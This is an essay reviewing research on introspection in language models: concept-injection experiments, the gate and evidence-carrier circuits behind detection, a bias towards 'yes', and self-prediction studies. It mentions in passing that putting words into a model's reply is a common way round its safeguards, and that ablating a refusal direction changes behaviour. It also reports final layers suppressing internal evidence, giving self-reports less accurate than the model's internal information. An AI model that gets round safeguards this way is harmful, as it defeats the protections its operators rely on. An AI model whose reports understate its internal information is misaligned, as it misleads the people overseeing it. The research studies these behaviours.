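In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test in which the experimenter controls the internal state that the model is asked about. He gave a model prompts such as "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector that represents bread. He then told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to the residual stream at one layer.

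Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In Opus 4.1, that layer was about two thirds of the way up the model. When he injected nothing, none of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials.

Naming the concept proves little, because adding a "bread" vector makes a model talk about bread anyway. The model's "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection is more informative, because it comes before any mention of the concept. But the vector might make the model say "yes" to everything, or make "yes" more likely because it leads to talking about bread. To test the first explanation, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. To test the second, he invited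 the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector before that point in the text, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the word didn't have this effect. The answer therefore depended partly on activations from earlier tokens.

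### How the detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection through Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 and examined features of the MLPs above it. Some of these features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Others, called evidence carriers, are most common just above the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates.

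A small example shows why the circuit needs two stages. Suppose an injection moves the stream by $d$ along some direction. A single neuron's activation can only rise or only fall with $d$, so it can't peak at zero. Two carriers, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-d)$, can together supply the size of the injection to a gate that computes 2 minus their sum, or zero if that is negative:

| Injection $d$ | First carrier | Second carrier | Gate |
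|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The real circuit has hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them matters much. When Macar and colleagues switched off all the carriers for the main gate, its activation roughly doubled. When they reset the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also injected the difference between two concepts in each direction. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both injections 23% of the time. A single "yes" direction couldn't explain this, because one of the two injections would push the model towards "no".

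The carriers write in directions that suppress the gates, so their output is suited to the gates that read it. But their activations represent the injection, and nothing in the analysis suggests that they represent the gates. The gates respond to what happened in the layers below.

The ability appears after pretraining. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The same team compared successive versions of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, didn't produce accurate detection. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, did. They then started from the version with supervised fine-tuning and trained it further in several ways:

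| Further training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

A negative value means that the model claimed to detect injections more often when there were none than when there were some. The effect didn't require any particular subject in the training data. Macar and colleagues didn't find out why comparing responses has this effect, and they studied the circuit mostly in one model.

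### A bias towards "yes"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections and Llama between 4% and 32%. Neither claimed to detect anything in the trials without an injection. (These rates leave out incoherent replies.)

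Like Lindsey, they found little bias towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions. They then tried questions closer to the original prompt. While injecting a concept into the model, they asked it whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model. For injections at many layers, it said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. Injections at those layers therefore seem to bias the model towards "yes" in this kind of conversation.

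The results were more convincing at other layers. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates are high, but lower than the rate at which it detected injections into itself. Lederman and Mahowald at first took the gap in detection rates between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in this interpretation when longer prompts about the model itself also produced low detection rates at early layers.

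The detection seems to carry little information about which concept the experimenter injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Correct guesses came later in the reply than wrong ones. Ending the injection before the reply began hardly changed the detection rate, but for injections in the middle or later layers, it made the model mention the right concept much less often. This fits the circuit in Gemma, where different concepts activate different carriers but suppress the same gates, so a gate can signal that something is unusual without preserving what it was.

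### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might have information about its own behaviour that another model can't easily learn. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about how it would reply to a given prompt, such as what the second character of its reply would be. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested both on new kinds of prompt. Both had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

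| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better, so the difference can't simply be that one model is more capable. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on data that included no questions about itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35% of the time and the old ones 22%.

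"Looking Inward" suggests that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", the model would first compute the continuation, "Fuji", and a later layer would then pick out the "u". The paper doesn't test this mechanism. Self-simulation would explain why the models did badly at predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a single forward pass leaves little room to simulate a long text.

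A model that simulates itself in this way can run the layers that normally produce the answer and read the result, so it doesn't need a description of itself. Some questions don't even require simulation. To predict whether it would agree that Paris is in Italy, a model only has to work out where Paris is.

Song, Hu and Mahowald dispute that such results show special access. As Lindsey summarises their argument, models predict other models better the more similar they are, and a model is most similar to itself. Lindsey concludes that a model benefits from having its own learned abstractions available, but that this doesn't show it is explicitly aware of how it processes information.

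### Which layers do the reading

In the Gemma circuit, gates at layer 45 and above read carriers that are most common at layer 38. In the experiment with the inserted word, later tokens read activations from earlier tokens. In the proposed self-simulation, a later layer reads an answer that earlier layers computed. In each case, a later part of the computation represents something about an earlier part, which is the reverse of a layer modelling the layer that reads it.

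Deep layers can affect shallow ones only through the text, so only layers above a state can use it directly in a report. Gemma was best at detecting concepts injected into its middle layers. Injections near the top made the model more likely to name the concept when the researchers started its reply with "Yes", but less likely to detect it unprompted. These results fit the idea that detection needs several layers above the injection, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

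Self-prediction could in principle require a model of later layers. Suppose a language model normally computes its answer only in its last two layers, and a question about that answer takes five more layers to process. Earlier layers would have to approximate the last two so that the network could predict its own output. Researchers could look for this by finding the layer at which each answer normally becomes decodable, then checking whether the network can still predict answers that become decodable only in the last few layers. If it can't, its successful predictions probably rely on answers it has already computed. Even if it can, researchers would still have to show that the earlier layers represent the later ones, since they might just have learned to solve the same problem sooner. Binder and colleagues also trained their networks specifically for self-prediction, so a positive result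 wouldn't show that ordinary training produces a model of later layers.

### Training for the final response

In an online discussion about whether to trust models' self-reports, one participant argued that backpropagation is a reason for distrust, because every error changes everything upstream that contributed to it. In a brain, the participant claimed, a neuron learns mainly from its neighbours, so a rare error may never change patterns far upstream. Human introspection may exist because it brings such patterns together and makes them more consistent. A language model's weights are fixed during a conversation, so introspection can't do this for it. The participant concluded that training for the final response has shaped whatever the model does when asked to introspect, and that human intuitions about self-reports don't apply.

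Others drew different conclusions from the same premise. One replied that patterns that escape optimization are more likely to be noise than accurate introspection. Accurate self-knowledge helps a system manage its own thinking, so thorough optimization might favour it. Even a false self-description could become true if the model used it to decide what to do. The original participant answered that transcripts don't yet look like the output of such a coherent system, because people who ask models to introspect tend to find what they were looking for. A false self-report can also be useful to the system that gives it.

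Another objection to the argument about brains was that if backpropagation corrects distant layers so much more efficiently, language models should need less data than people, but they need more. The participant replied that human attention lets distant patterns affect each other without any immediate error signal.

The gradient alone supports neither side. Training on final responses rewards an accurate self-report, like a spare unit's forecast, only if it lowers the loss. The loss may reward accuracy or a denial that sounds appropriate, and the injection experiments show signs of both. OLMo could not detect injections accurately before DPO, but it could afterward. But when Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose only from 0% to 7.3%. In the replication, even when a model denied an injection,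 its middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" at least ten times as strongly as they did without an injection. The last layers then suppressed this signal. Training had therefore left the models' answers less accurate than the information inside them.

### Whether predicting text rewards introspection

The main sceptical argument, given in the first section, is that predicting other people's text rewards modelling people well more than modelling oneself well. The training text contains many examples of people introspecting, but learning to continue them is closer to learning to act a part. The word "I" in that text almost never refers to the model, so even if a model could introspect, training on the text would do little to make it report the results as its own. Sceptics extend the argument to later training. They argue that a model can learn which answers users prefer, and can find a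 mistake in a proof by rereading what it has written, without examining its own states.

No model encounters an injected concept in training, so the introspective mechanism that detects it must have developed for something else. Lindsey suggests that a model predicts text better if it keeps track of how likely each token was, and that it can save computation by reusing its earlier predictions. After pretraining, comparing tokens with those predictions could also help it detect when a user has put words into its reply, a common way to get around a model's safeguards. He also suggests that models learn to represent the mental states of characters in a text, and that they may apply this ability to the assistant they play.

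Sceptics can accept much of this. Noticing an unusual combination of concepts helps with prediction, but it doesn't require the model to represent the combination as its own thought. The failure of base models in the injection experiments also supports the view that pretraining rewards introspection little, if at all. The DPO results are harder for sceptics to explain, because DPO didn't reward detecting injections either. Comparing better and worse responses may lead a model to represent its confidence in the middle layers, and later layers may learn to use this when deciding whether to answer or admit ignorance. Nobody has shown that this happens in DPO, and here too the later layers would be reading the earlier ones.
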